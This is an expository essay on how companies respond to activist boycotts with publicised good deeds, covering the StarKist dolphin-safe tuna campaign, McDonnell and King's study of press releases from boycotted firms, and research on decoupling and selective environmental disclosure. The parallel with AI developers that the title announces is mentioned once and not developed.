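# How companies answer activist criticism with claims of social responsibility, and how AI developers do the same

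## How activist campaigns threaten a firm's image, and the replies open to it

When activists publicly attack a company over one of its practices, the company can change the practice, try to improve its public image, do both, or do neither. Economists, sociologists and management scholars have studied these exchanges largely through consumer boycotts in the United States, which can be dated from newspaper reports. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models of their day, face the same choice when critics attack their safety record.

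Activists engage in private politics when they try to change a company's conduct by pressing it directly instead of going through government. The economist David Baron introduced the term, and his *Private Politics* (2003) applied it to any conflict that the parties try to resolve without relying on lawmakers or the courts. Public politics is the older route through legislatures, agencies and courts. By 2005, when Baron and Diermeier published *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, many activists had concluded that opponents could block that route too easily. Activists who use private politics usually want a concession, a change by the company that grants some or all of their demands.

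### The campaign against StarKist

In the eastern tropical Pacific, yellowfin tuna swim beneath dolphins. From the late 1950s, fishing fleets found the tuna by following the dolphins, then drew a huge net called a purse seine around both, drowning many of the dolphins. Early in 1988 the biologist Samuel LaBudde, who had taken a job as cook on a Panamanian tuna boat, came home with five hours of secretly shot video. Earth Island Institute, the San Francisco environmental group that backed him, sent the footage to broadcasters and schools. On 11 April, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *United States consumers boycott tuna to protect dolphins, 1988-1990*, a coalition of environmental groups called a boycott, and protesters picketed the Long Beach offices of H. J. Heinz, whose StarKist subsidiary was the largest tuna canner in the world. Earth Island Institute combined this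 private politics with legal action. That same week, according to the Los Angeles Times's *The State* (1988), it sued a federal agency for failing to enforce the law that protects marine mammals.

*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) quotes Earth Island's executive director on the aim of the Heinz boycott. He wanted to brand Heinz, which sold wholesome food to families, as the world's largest slaughterer of dolphins, an image "dramatically opposed to where the company wanted to position itself". He did not claim that the boycott would visibly reduce Heinz's revenue.

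During the campaign, StarKist announced that it would fund research into acoustic and electromagnetic signals to calm dolphins and guide them out of the nets. This was a prosocial claim, a company's public statement that it is doing something of social benefit. It came a few days before a planned protest at Heinz's annual meeting. The company's spokesman, Erik Bloemendaal, told the Los Angeles Times (*Star-Kist to Fund Research to Lower Dolphin Killings*) that the timing was a coincidence and that Heinz had been looking at the idea since the start of the year. He would not say how much funding the research would receive. Earth Island's Todd Steiner called the project "a public relations scam".

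Bloemendaal later said that the company had run focus groups, tracked telephone complaints and worried about where StarKist would find enough fish if it gave up the dolphin-associated catch. In December 1989 Heinz's chief executive, Anthony O'Reilly, had lunch with Jerry Moss, a record-company chairman who supported the campaign. O'Reilly asked how strongly the public felt, and whether environmentalists realised that StarKist was reducing the number of deaths every year. Moss replied that people wanted the dolphins left alone and would pay extra for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Film Turns Tide for Dolphins at StarKist Tuna* (1990) takes its account of the lunch mostly from Heinz's own vice president for corporate affairs, and the account flatters the company. Even so, by this account Moss told O'Reilly that the defence the company had been relying on, the falling number of deaths, no longer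 worked.

On 12 April 1990, StarKist announced that it would stop buying tuna caught in association with dolphins. Bumble Bee and Van Camp, which sold the Chicken of the Sea brand, made matching pledges within hours. The three companies together sold about 75% of the tuna that Americans ate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tuna Canners Pledge Policy to Protect Dolphin* (1990).

### Why steady sales do not protect a company

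Americans ate more tuna during the boycott, as Reason's *Sorry, Charley* (1990) pointed out, although the canners feared that the campaign was slowing the growth. Consumers often tell researchers that they support a boycott and then keep buying the product. The sociologist Brayden King therefore asked why boycotts ever work. His paper *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) distinguishes two ways to hurt a company. In market disruption, activists interfere with its revenue or its access to capital. In mediated disruption, they work through third parties, chiefly the press. Newspapers repeat their accusations, and people who would never have read a leaflet come to connect the company with the problem. Mediated disruption creates a reputational threat, the danger that public criticism will lower a company's standing with the audiences it depends on. Some activists have given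 up on market disruption. Baron and Diermeier report that the Rainforest Action Network avoids the word "boycott" because it found lost sales too hard to demonstrate to its targets, so it attacks their brands instead.

The evidence is strongest for campaigns' effects on investors. King studied 133 boycotts reported in American newspapers between 1990 and 2005, comparing each target's share price over two days with the price predicted from its usual relation to the market. On average, the price fell by half a percent when activists announced the boycott and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). These declines are small, and they reflect investors' expectations rather than the company's actual losses. In an earlier study of protests, King and Sarah Soule found declines of between 0.4% and 1.0%. The number of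 protesters made no difference, according to BYU News's *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines*, which is consistent with protests affecting firms through media coverage.

Officials also react to boycotts. Timothy Werner and Mary-Hunter McDonnell examined 203 boycotts and found that politicians returned more of the boycotted companies' campaign contributions, and that the companies testified less often before committees and won fewer government contracts. In an interview with Brooks in *Q&A*, Werner said that politicians fear for their own reputations if voters associate them with a tainted firm. King reasons that a company also needs a good image to keep its employees and suppliers, but his data do not measure resignations or broken contracts.

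A good reputation only partly protects a company. In King's data, the share prices of the most admired companies held up at first, but boycotts against them drew 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts against companies outside *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired firms. Heinz had the kind of reputation that makes an accusation newsworthy.

About a quarter of prominent boycotts end in some concession. The share for all boycotts is probably lower, since this figure excludes the many that no national newspaper covered. Most boycotted companies therefore refuse to concede, and they have several ways to resist.

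### The possible replies

Impression management is a deliberate effort by a person or organisation to shape how others see them. A firm can use four of the five replies below for this purpose without changing the practice that activists criticise. It can also use a concession to improve its image.

| Reply | Does it acknowledge the critic? | Does it change the practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | Yes, and it treats the complaint as worth meeting | Yes, if the company carries it out |
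| Announce unrelated good deeds | No | No |
| Give an account (a denial, excuse, justification or apology) | Yes, even where it rejects the charge | Not by itself |
| Attack the critic | Yes, as someone the public should not trust | No |
| Stay silent | No | No, unless the company changes it quietly |

Companies combine these replies. O'Reilly gave an account when he pointed out that dolphin deaths were falling. StarKist's research grant fits between two rows of the table because it was a good deed on the subject of the complaint but let the company keep buying the same fish. King has suggested, in remarks published by Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, that with so many campaigns competing for attention, a target might do better to stay silent and "wait it out".

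Publicising a good deed appeals to managers because it avoids the drawbacks of both disputing an accusation and conceding it. If Heinz had bought newspaper space to argue that its suppliers killed fewer dolphins than Earth Island claimed, every reader would have learned, or been reminded, that they killed dolphins. McDonnell and King argue that answering an accusation directly gives it credence, and King adds that counterclaims in the press prolong the coverage and make the company look defensive. A concession ends the quarrel but shows the public that the activists had a point. A press release about a school programme or disaster relief reaches the same newspapers and readers, costs little, and puts something favourable beside the accusation, which then makes up a smaller part of what people hear about the company. McDonnell and King call this diluting the criticism, and they tested the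 idea on 221 cases of a company facing a boycott. They also write that prosocial claims "refute" activists, which seems inconsistent with dilution unless the claims contradict only the broad impression that the company is bad, and not the specific charge.

Baron and Diermeier's model of a campaign makes the incentive plainer. The activist makes a demand, promises a reward if the company complies (public praise, say, or a seal of approval) and threatens harm if it refuses. Let π stand for the company's profit, x₀ for its current practice, x₁ for the practice demanded, r for the reward and h for the harm. The company concedes only if

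π(x₁) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

In an invented example, a company's profit is 100 under its current practice and 94 under the new one, the reward for conceding is worth 1, and the threatened harm is 8. The company concedes, because that leaves it with 95, while refusing leaves it with 92. If it can spend less than 1 on publicity that cuts the harm to 4, refusing leaves it with more than 95, so it keeps its current practice. Seen this way, a prosocial claim is an attempt to reduce the threatened harm without changing the practice. In the model, activists also demand more of a company that is more likely to yield, and threaten it with more harm, which gives the company another reason to avoid conceding visibly.

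The weakness is that publicity may not reduce h much, or for long. CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021), in an account of King's work, describes a statement as the easiest reply a company can make, but a statement is risky if no action follows.

The model also helps explain why the other canners followed StarKist in 1990 without being urged to. A company that concedes alone takes on costs that its competitors avoid, so it has reason to want them to concede too, and they have reason to do so before the activists target them. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands, its chief executive offered to telephone the next two banks on the network's list and urge them to do the same.

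### Motive and effect

Arguments about corporate replies often confuse why a company replied as it did with whether the reply changed anything. Replies can be classed as symbolic or substantive without judging the company's sincerity. A symbolic reply changes what the company says or displays but not the criticised practice, while a substantive reply changes the practice, whether or not anyone announces it.

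StarKist's concession was real, though a company with no feeling for dolphins could have made the same decision. All three canners gave consumer pressure as the main reason for their pledges. In Deseret News' *Tuna canners net praise with dolphin policy*, O'Reilly spoke of "increased consumer concern for the environment". Bills before Congress would have required labels telling shoppers whether a can of tuna was safe for dolphins, and StarKist's market research indicated that customers would accept a price rise of a few cents. StarKist undertook to buy only tuna that an observer on the boat had certified, according to a wire report in the Los Angeles Times (1990). Two days after the announcement, about a dozen activists from Greenpeace and Earth Island protested in Newport Beach, California, and urged shoppers to avoid tuna until the labelled cans arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times'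 *Tuna Boycott Not Over Yet, Activists Say* (1990). Environmental groups had every reason to look for a breach, but by December they were satisfied with StarKist's performance so far, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

Bumble Bee had made a matching pledge on the same day. Late in 1990 Earth Island took out full-page advertisements alleging that the company and its Thai owner, Unicord, were still accepting tuna from nets that killed dolphins. Bumble Bee denied it, offered to open its records to "any responsible environmental groups", and urged the public to donate elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times explained in *‘Dolphin-Safe’ Claims Remain Cause for Debate* that outsiders could not easily tell who was right, because federal rules were not due until the following year and the canners were largely checking themselves. Even if Bumble Bee's president had meant what he said in April, the pledge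 would still have failed if a cannery in Thailand let through tuna caught in those nets. Scholars call a lasting gap between policy and practice "decoupling".

The questions of motive and effect also require different evidence. The evidence for motive is the timing of an announcement, its cost, and what managers said to one another beforehand. All of it can be disputed, as the quarrel over StarKist's research grant showed. Effect is easier to check in principle, because observers can board the boats and auditors can read the purchase orders.

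Even a substantive reply may do less good than its supporters hope. In April 1990 August Felando, who spoke for the American boat owners, said the canners' decision would be "horribly counterproductive" because foreign boats with looser rules would keep setting nets around dolphins and sell the catch elsewhere, while American crews turned to younger tuna that had not yet bred. Felando had an interest in saying so, but by December an Earth Island campaigner was also complaining that Italian canneries were buying up cheap yellowfin caught by setting nets around dolphins. Over the longer run, dolphin deaths fell steeply. Earth Island's David Phillips, in *25th Anniversary of Dolphin Safe Tuna*, puts them at 80,000 to 100,000 a year in the late 1980s and gives an official count of 880 for 2012. Congress passed a law on dolphin-safe labels in November 1990, seven months after StarKist's announcement,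 so these figures don't show how much of the decline was due to the company's decision and how much to the law.

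## What boycotted firms announce in the following months

StarKist announced its research grant just before a planned protest, and its spokesman called the timing a coincidence. A single case can't settle that sort of dispute, so McDonnell and King looked for a pattern across many. They studied companies that faced a nationally reported boycott in the United States between 1990 and 2005, and counted the good deeds each one announced in the six months before and after the boycott. They then compared the change with that at similar companies outside the boycott sample. The boycotted companies announced more, by roughly one extra press release each. That result has held up under several checks, but the findings about which companies respond most are shakier.

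### The boycotts and the press releases

Coders searched six large American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and *USA Today*, for the word "boycott" and kept boycotts of publicly traded companies. They found 195 boycotts with 237 targets, since some campaigns named several companies. Twelve targets lacked full financial data and four were taken over during the year, which left 221.

The boycotters' causes ran across the political spectrum, from animal rights and labour disputes to opposition to abortion and gay marriage, and varied in seriousness. In 2001 the Rainbow/PUSH Coalition, a civil rights organisation, boycotted Toyota over a commercial it considered racially offensive. In 1996 the American String Teachers Association boycotted Burger King over a commercial that made cellists look nerdy.

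For each target, McDonnell and King then searched the two largest press-release services, PR Newswire and Business Wire, for prosocial claims, meaning releases in which the company associated itself with causes such as disaster relief, environmental protection, education, the arts and diversity. They excluded award announcements and releases from other organisations, because the company does not control their timing. The search found 1,283 releases over the twelve months around the boycotts. Press releases suit the question better than annual reports because a company can issue one within days.

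The sample comes from newspapers, whose reporters favour campaigns against famous companies, and it contains no boycott that the national press ignored. McDonnell and King think the targets of ignored boycotts probably did nothing in reply. If so, the average response across all boycotts is smaller than the one they measured. Even the boycotts in the sample got modest coverage. After the first day's reports, the six newspapers printed an average of 1.82 further articles about each boycott over six months, and 18 about the most heavily covered one.

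### Comparing targets with similar companies

The average target issued 2.42 prosocial releases in the six months before the boycott and 3.37 in the six months after. This increase alone is weak evidence that the boycotts caused it, because large companies in general might have been publicising more good deeds over time. McDonnell and King therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

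To build the comparison group, the researchers randomly drew three companies for each target from the 500 largest publicly traded firms of that year, all in the same band as the target in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies. They counted the prosocial releases of all 663 companies. From each set of three, they kept the company whose count before the boycott was closest to the target's, using size to break ties. In the resulting 221 pairs, the targets and their matches did not differ significantly in earlier claims, reputation, size, profitability or total press output.

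| Average number of prosocial releases | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 | +0.95 |
| Matched companies | 2.61 | 2.41 | −0.20 |

The matched companies' average of 2.41 releases after the boycott date comes from the average for all 442 companies, 2.89, and the targets' average, 3.37 (2 × 2.89 − 3.37 = 2.41). The targets' average rose by 0.95 and the matched companies' fell by 0.20, a difference of 1.15 releases per company. The matched companies' output fell to 92% of its earlier level. If the targets' output had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 2.42 releases per company to about 2.23. They issued 3.37, or 1.51 times as many.

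McDonnell and King estimated the same quantity with a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary widely from one company to the next. In simplified form it is

log(expected claims) = company's usual level + a × After + b × (After × Boycotted) + c × log(other releases).

"After" equals 1 in the six months following the boycott's announcement and 0 before it, and "Boycotted" equals 1 for targets and 0 for their matches. The coefficient b therefore measures how much more the targets changed than their matches. The estimate was 0.455, with a standard error of 0.094. Because the model uses logarithms, this means a boycott was associated with about 58% more prosocial releases than the company would otherwise have issued (e^0.455 ≈ 1.58). Given the standard error, the plausible range is about 1.3 to 1.9 times as many. A second version of the model gave an estimate of 0.432, or 1.54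 times as many.

The increase was small in absolute terms. Prosocial claims rose from roughly 4% of the average target's press releases to roughly 6%, while the number of other releases stayed at about 54 per half-year. Responses also varied between companies. One target issued 12 fewer prosocial releases after its boycott and another issued 17 more, while 127 of the 442 companies in the comparison issued none in either period.

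Matching companies partly on their recent number of claims can exaggerate an effect. Some comparison companies may have had an unusually busy half-year when researchers chose them, and the later drop back towards normal would look like a difference between the groups. However, this could account for at most the 0.20 by which the matched companies fell. It would not explain the targets' own rise of 0.95.

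A more serious gap is that the main comparison did not match companies by industry. McDonnell and King left industry out partly because activists usually target the largest or most admired company in an industry, which often has no close rival of equal standing. A campaign against one company can also frighten its competitors into making claims of their own, which would make them unsuitable for comparison. As a check, they paired each of 50 randomly chosen targets with the company nearest to it in size in the same industry. These rivals were smaller and less admired than the targets. The rivals' prosocial releases fell slightly, from 2.10 to 1.86, and the regression gave similar results.

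McDonnell and King also found this rise in an earlier draft of the study, which used five newspapers and a different set of matched companies. In that draft, 168 boycotted companies went from 3.30 releases to 4.31, while companies matched at random by size gained 0.17.

A boycott usually follows something the company did, such as running an offensive commercial or closing a plant. The bad publicity from that event might have prompted the extra releases even if no one had called a boycott. Both versions compare boycotted companies with untroubled ones, so neither can separate the effect of the boycott from the effect of the bad publicity.

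### Which companies respond most

To explain why some targets announced more than others, McDonnell and King looked only at the 221 boycotted companies and considered three factors: the number of further newspaper articles about the boycott, the company's standing in *Fortune*'s ranking, and the number of prosocial claims it had made beforehand. *Fortune* compiles the ranking by surveying executives and industry analysts. McDonnell and King scored companies from 0 to 3, with 0 for the 37% that were unranked and 3 for the top third of the ranked ones. They also corrected for each company's likelihood of facing a boycott, since activists do not pick targets at random, and estimated that likelihood from how often activists had boycotted the company and its industry in the previous five years.

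All three factors had positive coefficients. The sizes given in the text of the article, however, do not match its table of results.

| Difference between two targets | Effect stated in the text | Coefficient in the table | Effect it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more newspaper article | 12% more claims | 0.130 | 14% more |
| Top third of the ranking instead of the middle third | 30% more claims | 0.0898 | 9% more |
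| One more prosocial claim before the boycott | rate "increased by 1.30" | 0.133 | 14% more |

The first mismatch is trivial, but the second matters more because others have repeated the 30% figure. Moving three steps up the reputation scale, from an unranked company to one in the top third, would give 31%, so the text may describe the wrong pair of companies. The table also marks the reputation coefficient as significant, although it is 1.6 times its standard error, below the conventional threshold of roughly 1.96.

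McDonnell and King predicted that companies with more past claims would increase them more, but their model estimates the number of claims after the boycott, not the change. A company that is always announcing good deeds will have a high number whether or not anyone boycotts it, and the counts before and after were closely correlated, at 0.83. A company that had issued one more release than another before the boycott issued about 14% more afterwards, which for the average target is only about half a release and so does not show a larger increase. In the draft, where McDonnell and King did analyse the change in claims, its correlation with past claims was practically zero.

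Press attention has the strongest support of the three because its effect was positive and significant in both the draft and the published article.

#### Threat amplification

McDonnell and King also found that newspaper coverage had a stronger effect on companies already in the habit of making prosocial claims, a pattern they called threat amplification. In their fullest model, each additional article was associated with about 8% more claims from a company that had made none before the boycott, and about 18% more from a company that had made three.

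They suggest several reasons. A company with a record of such announcements has staff who know how to produce them and an audience that expects them. It also has past claims to live up to, and the more newspapers repeat an accusation, the more hypocritical the company will look if it stops making such claims. Alternatively, heavy coverage may simply give the public relations department more occasions to make its usual announcements.

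McDonnell and King found that, among companies with three past claims, those under heavy coverage were more than twice as likely as those under light coverage to issue at least four releases after the boycott. But they set "light" at one standard deviation below the average, which is less than zero because the average was 1.82 articles and the standard deviation was 2.10. Every boycott in the sample had at least one article, so the real contrast between the least and most covered boycotts differs somewhat from the one in their graph.

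#### Buffering

The other combined effect runs the opposite way. Among companies that had made few prosocial claims, the admired ones responded more strongly to a boycott, as one would expect if they had more to lose, but among those that had made many, the admired ones responded less. McDonnell and King call this buffering, and explain that an admired company that has publicised its good works for years believes they already protect it and sees little to gain from announcing more.

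They express the pattern as the chance that a target will issue at least four prosocial releases in the six months after the boycott.

| Claims before the boycott | Unranked company | Highly ranked company |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 1% | 8% |
| Six | about 30% | about 30% |
| Ten | nearly 70% | a little over 50% |

These figures are broadly consistent with the regression table, whose coefficients put the crossover at between five and six past claims.

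The data don't record what managers thought, so they can't show whether admired companies feel protected. A company that already issues ten such releases in half a year may instead have run out of good deeds to publicise. McDonnell and King suggested something similar in their draft, writing that companies doing a great deal of social action might lack the capacity to do more.

A stronger reason for doubt is that the draft's results for reputation were nearly the reverse of the published ones. In the draft, a good reputation went with a smaller increase among companies with few past claims and a larger increase among those with more than about three. McDonnell and King explained this pattern just as plausibly, arguing that companies that had built their reputation on good works had the most to defend when activists attacked it.

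The sample, the scale for past claims and the outcome all changed between the two versions. The draft measured the change in claims, while the article measured the number of claims after the boycott. A different scoring of reputation is unlikely to explain the reversal, because McDonnell and King tried the draft's scoring method on the published data and got much the same answer. An effect that changes sign when researchers measure the outcome differently is unreliable, so buffering is best treated as a hypothesis.

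### What the releases contained

None of the press releases that companies issued after a boycott mentioned the boycott. This is the study's best evidence that the companies were trying to dilute the criticism rather than answer it. StarKist's grant was unusual because it at least concerned dolphins. A company that activists accused of discrimination could announce a gift to an orchestra without mentioning the accusation.

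McDonnell and King also compared the releases themselves and found that boycotted companies issued more announcements of the usual kind. Releases issued after a boycott were no longer than earlier ones. They were no more likely to announce a gift of money or involve a partner organisation, and the gifts were no larger. McDonnell and King attribute the similarity to routine, because a large company's public relations staff write such releases all year round.

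*Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*, a news item from Georgetown University, where McDonnell then taught, misreports two numbers from the study. According to the item, boycotts lead highly reputable companies to raise their corporate philanthropy "by up to 30 percent", and boycotted firms made up to 12% more public statements about their good works. In the study, 12% is the increase for each additional newspaper story about the boycott, and the average target's total increase was 39%. The 30% is the difference in the rate of press releases between companies in the top and middle bands of the ranking, not an increase in giving.

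The study could not have shown a rise in philanthropy, because it did not measure giving. If the number of releases grows and the average gift per release stays the same, the total that companies announce will grow. But a company can increase its announced total by publicising donations it would previously have made quietly. A researcher would need the companies' donation records to find out whether giving itself rose.

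In the same news item, McDonnell conceded that the charitable work was not necessarily in the field that the activists cared about, "but I think the activists would still consider it a positive." Some might, but Earth Island's campaigners dismissed a grant for research on saving dolphins as a public relations scam, and they would probably have thought even less of a grant to an unrelated cause, such as a ballet company.

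In the draft, McDonnell and King found a correlation below 0.01 between whether a company gave in to the boycotters and how much it increased its claims of social responsibility. Companies therefore seem to publicise good works whether or not they concede. McDonnell and King did not record in either version of the study whether companies changed their operations, so a company that made more announcements may or may not have reformed the practice being boycotted.

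### Responses to other kinds of attack

Boycotts reported in American newspapers are a narrow sample to generalize from. A few later studies have examined what companies report or donate after other kinds of campaigns, but none repeats McDonnell and King's count of press releases.

The largest study, *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,211 allegations by non-governmental organisations, such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, that a company had misled the public about its environmental or social record. The allegations were made against 286 listed companies in 24 countries between 2011 and 2022. Brendel and colleagues matched each accused company with others in the same industry that were similar in size and in earlier values of the outcome being measured. They tracked both groups from two years before the allegation to two years after it.

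Accused companies reported more on the subject of the complaint, though not in every case. After an allegation about waste, a company became 3.3 percentage points more likely than matched companies to report initiatives for reducing waste, although its hazardous waste did not fall. After an allegation about biodiversity, it became 8 points more likely to report on its impact on wildlife and habitats or its efforts to limit that impact. Companies accused of misleading customers about prices became 4.9 points more likely to have a code of conduct that commits them to fair competition. Brendel and colleagues report no increase in policies to protect customers' health and safety among companies accused over consumer health. They urge caution about all these results because the samples are small and companies report in different ways.

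These companies seem to have addressed the complaint, while the boycotted companies changed the subject, but much of that difference may come from what the researchers chose to count. Brendel and colleagues looked for reports on waste after allegations about waste, so they would have missed a donation to a children's hospital. They also recorded only whether a company reported on a subject in a given year. A company that had always published a page on recycling and expanded it to ten pages after an attack would count as unchanged. And because they drew their comparison companies from the same industry, untargeted rivals may also have begun reporting more, which would make the estimate smaller than the true response. McDonnell and King had tried to avoid this risk.

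Research on street protest is less useful here. Santi and Torsin (2026), in *Climate strikes and corporate emissions*, compared American companies by how close their headquarters were to the September 2019 climate strikes, but they studied emissions rather than public claims.

After an earthquake in Sichuan province killed nearly 70,000 people in 2008, online campaigners in China circulated rankings of how much each company had donated. Wang Shi, the chairman of Vanke, the country's largest property developer, had pledged two million yuan, about $290,000, and had remarked that such needs were traditionally the government's responsibility. The reaction hurt Vanke's image and share price, and Wang apologised and offered another 100 million yuan. The drinks company Wang Lao Ji had given 100 million yuan unprompted, and demand for its herbal tea rose sharply.

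Xiaowei Rose Luo describes the episode in INSEAD's *Cyber activists are gaining influence over corporations*. Luo, Jianjun Zhang and Christopher Marquis studied 613 large listed Chinese companies and found that the campaign worked by inviting comparison between companies, and that those with the most exposed image were readiest to donate. These included companies of high social and political standing, which fits McDonnell and King's idea that admired companies have more to lose. Property developers were also among them. Users had posted photographs of the rubble and blamed shoddy materials, and developers who had built nothing unsafe came under as much pressure as the guilty ones. This kind of spillover within an industry led McDonnell and King to choose their matched companies from other industries.

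The Chinese case still differs from an American boycott because the campaigners were complaining about the size of the donations, so Vanke was granting their demand when it gave more. A company under attack for unsafe buildings would have been changing the subject by making the same donation. It is also hard to say how much the 613 companies would have given without the campaign, since all were responding to the same disaster and many would have donated something anyway.

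Foreign multinationals faced similar questions about their earthquake donations. *Dared to Care*, a study of their responses, found that companies replied sooner when they appeared vulnerable, and also when business norms in their home country agreed with what the campaigners wanted. The two factors had different effects on how much the companies did. Speed and scale are therefore separate parts of a response, and a count of press releases measures neither very well. In McDonnell and King's count, a release about a school visit counts the same as one about a multimillion-dollar relief fund, whether they came out the morning after the boycott began or five months later.

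## Whether conduct changes along with the claims

To find out whether boycotted companies also change the practices activists criticize, researchers need to compare each company's press releases with a record of what it did. Some compare a written policy with the transactions it should have led to, or check whether a company's published figures cover its worst pollution. Others score policies and results separately, or use software to find promises too vague to test. Most of this evidence suggests that companies under pressure adopt policies more readily than they improve their results. There are exceptions, and researchers disagree about what should count as real change.

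### Comparing a policy with what the company did

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, in 1977 after studying schools. The schools adopted standards that satisfied the government and the community, while teaching went on much as before. An organisation that does this keeps its good standing with outsiders without changing its routines. Later researchers found decoupling elsewhere. At one small liberal arts college, an affirmative action officer issued the policy statements that the law required but kept discretion over hiring and promotion.

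Cases like these show that decoupling happens, but not how often or in which organisations. To find that out, researchers need to compare what companies adopt with what they carry out, across many companies. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, did this for executive pay. Under a long-term incentive plan, a company grants its top executives shares or cash that they receive only if it meets profit targets over several years. Investors wanted such plans, while chief executives had reason to prefer safer pay. Many companies announced a plan and then granted little or nothing under it. This was especially common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been doing badly. Companies that adopted the plans early were more likely to use them to tie pay to performance, whereas later adopters may mainly have wanted to look respectable.

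In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) add two details from their earlier research. Companies that did not use their plans at once never used them. Plans that companies justified as serving shareholders' interests were also financially no different from plans announced without that justification, so the wording of an announcement did not indicate what the plan was worth.

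Share buybacks gave researchers a second test. A board authorises the company to buy back a set number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders, and releases parts of the plan to the press. The plan does not say exactly when the company will buy, and nothing obliges it to buy at all. Researchers can therefore compare the number of shares authorised with the number bought. For example, if a board authorised ten million and the company bought one million, it carried out a tenth of its policy. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed large American companies over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Companies were more likely to leave their plans unused when the chief executive had power over the board, or when their leaders had learned, from experience or from contacts at other companies, that a policy could go unused. Finance scholars had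 published many studies of how share prices reacted to buyback announcements, but they had not considered that the buybacks might not happen, so investors had little prompting to check.

The pressure in these studies came from investors who wanted more control over managers, and a company might behave differently when a boycott threatens its reputation. The method also works only for policies that promise a quantity. An auditor could have checked Bumble Bee's tuna pledge against its purchase records, but a promise to "respect human rights" gives no number to check. Even buybacks are hard to judge, because a company never clearly breaks a plan that has no deadline.

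### Published figures that leave out the worst

A company can mislead people with figures that are all true. In selective disclosure, it publishes many figures about its minor effects on the environment and omits those about its major ones, so it looks more open than it is. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this by comparing how many figures a company published with how much of its environmental damage those figures covered.

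They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies do. Trucost divided each company's revenue among the industries it worked in, and used national pollution registers to decide which of more than 700 indicators, each a pollutant or natural resource, were relevant to it. Trucost then searched the company's reports and website and counted the indicators for which the company gave a worldwide quantity. A company that admitted releasing arsenic into rivers without saying how much got no credit. To weight the indicators, Trucost estimated the quantity of each from the company's revenue and multiplied it by a price for the harm, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas.

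For a company with n relevant indicators, let dᵢ equal 1 if it publishes indicator i and 0 if it does not, and let cᵢ be the estimated cost of the damage. Then

absolute disclosure ratio: A = Σdᵢ / n

weighted disclosure ratio: W = Σdᵢcᵢ / Σcᵢ

selective disclosure: S = A − W.

S runs from nearly −1 to nearly +1, and a higher score means more selective disclosure. In an invented example, a paint manufacturer has four relevant indicators and publishes three of them.

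| Indicator | Estimated damage | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Landfill waste | $1 million | Yes |
| Greenhouse gases | $2 million | Yes |
| Solvent vapour | $6.5 million | No |

The manufacturer has published three of four indicators, so A is 0.75. Those three account for $3.5 million of its $10 million in damage, so W is 0.35 and S, which is A minus W, is 0.40. If it published only the solvent figure, A would be 0.25, W would be 0.65 and S would be −0.40. The manufacturer would look secretive even though it had disclosed most of the harm.

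Companies that publish everything and companies that publish nothing both score zero on selective disclosure. In an earlier draft of *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel reran their analysis without the companies that published nothing and got nearly identical results.

The published study, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, covers 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. Its main finding is that companies doing more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. In the draft, a company one standard deviation worse than average in environmental performance scored about 0.1 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation. Among heavy polluters, disclosure was even less selective where the home country had more environmental groups or stronger civil liberties, though neither factor made a difference to companies in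 general. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, conclude that regulators and campaigners watch heavy polluters more closely, which makes it harder for these companies to get away with greenwashing (making their environmental conduct look better than it is).

There are reasons to be cautious about this. In the draft, the average score was −0.106 for companies listed on a foreign stock exchange and −0.051 for the rest. Marquis and Toffel describe the second group as engaging in selective disclosure nearly twice as much. But both scores are negative, which means that companies in both groups tended to publish their more damaging figures. Greenhouse gases may explain much of this, because they are the largest source of damage in some industries and governments were already pressing companies to report them. As Marquis and Toffel point out,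 a steel or cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score. People living beside the plant might still want to know what else it releases.

Trucost's estimates are another weakness. They start from a company's revenue and the typical pollution of its industries, so a company with unusually clean factories may get the same damage figure as a competitor with dirty ones. The researchers also could not observe motives, and they accept that some selective disclosure may be inadvertent.

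The measure also does not directly assess conduct. The paint manufacturer could lower its score from 0.40 to zero by publishing the solvent figure, without capturing any of the vapour.

### Scoring policies and results separately

Researchers can study whether conduct changes along with claims by scoring what each company says separately from what happens there. Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026), in *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure*, did this with 156 indicators of social and environmental performance at listed American companies. On workplace safety, for example, they coded policies, reports and training programmes as symbolic, and rates of accidents, injuries and occupational illness as substantive. If two companies have the same safety policy but accidents fall at only one of them, that company gets a higher substantive score even though their symbolic scores are the same.

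The researchers combined many indicators into one score by comparing every pair of companies in an industry. A company outranks another if it does at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. Its score is the number of companies it outranks minus the number that outrank it. With this method, the researchers don't have to decide how many injuries are as bad as a ton of carbon dioxide. But the method can't rank a company with fewer injuries against one with lower emissions, and such ties become more common as the number of indicators grows.

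Bams and colleagues used a computer program to group similar companies and found three types in every industry. Some companies had good results and made few claims, some made many claims and had poor results, and the rest were middling on both. The researchers then compared the companies' scores with records from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Companies with high substantive scores released less toxic pollution and were less likely to face penalties. Those with high symbolic scores released more and were penalised more, perhaps because companies that expect a penalty announce new targets to soften it.

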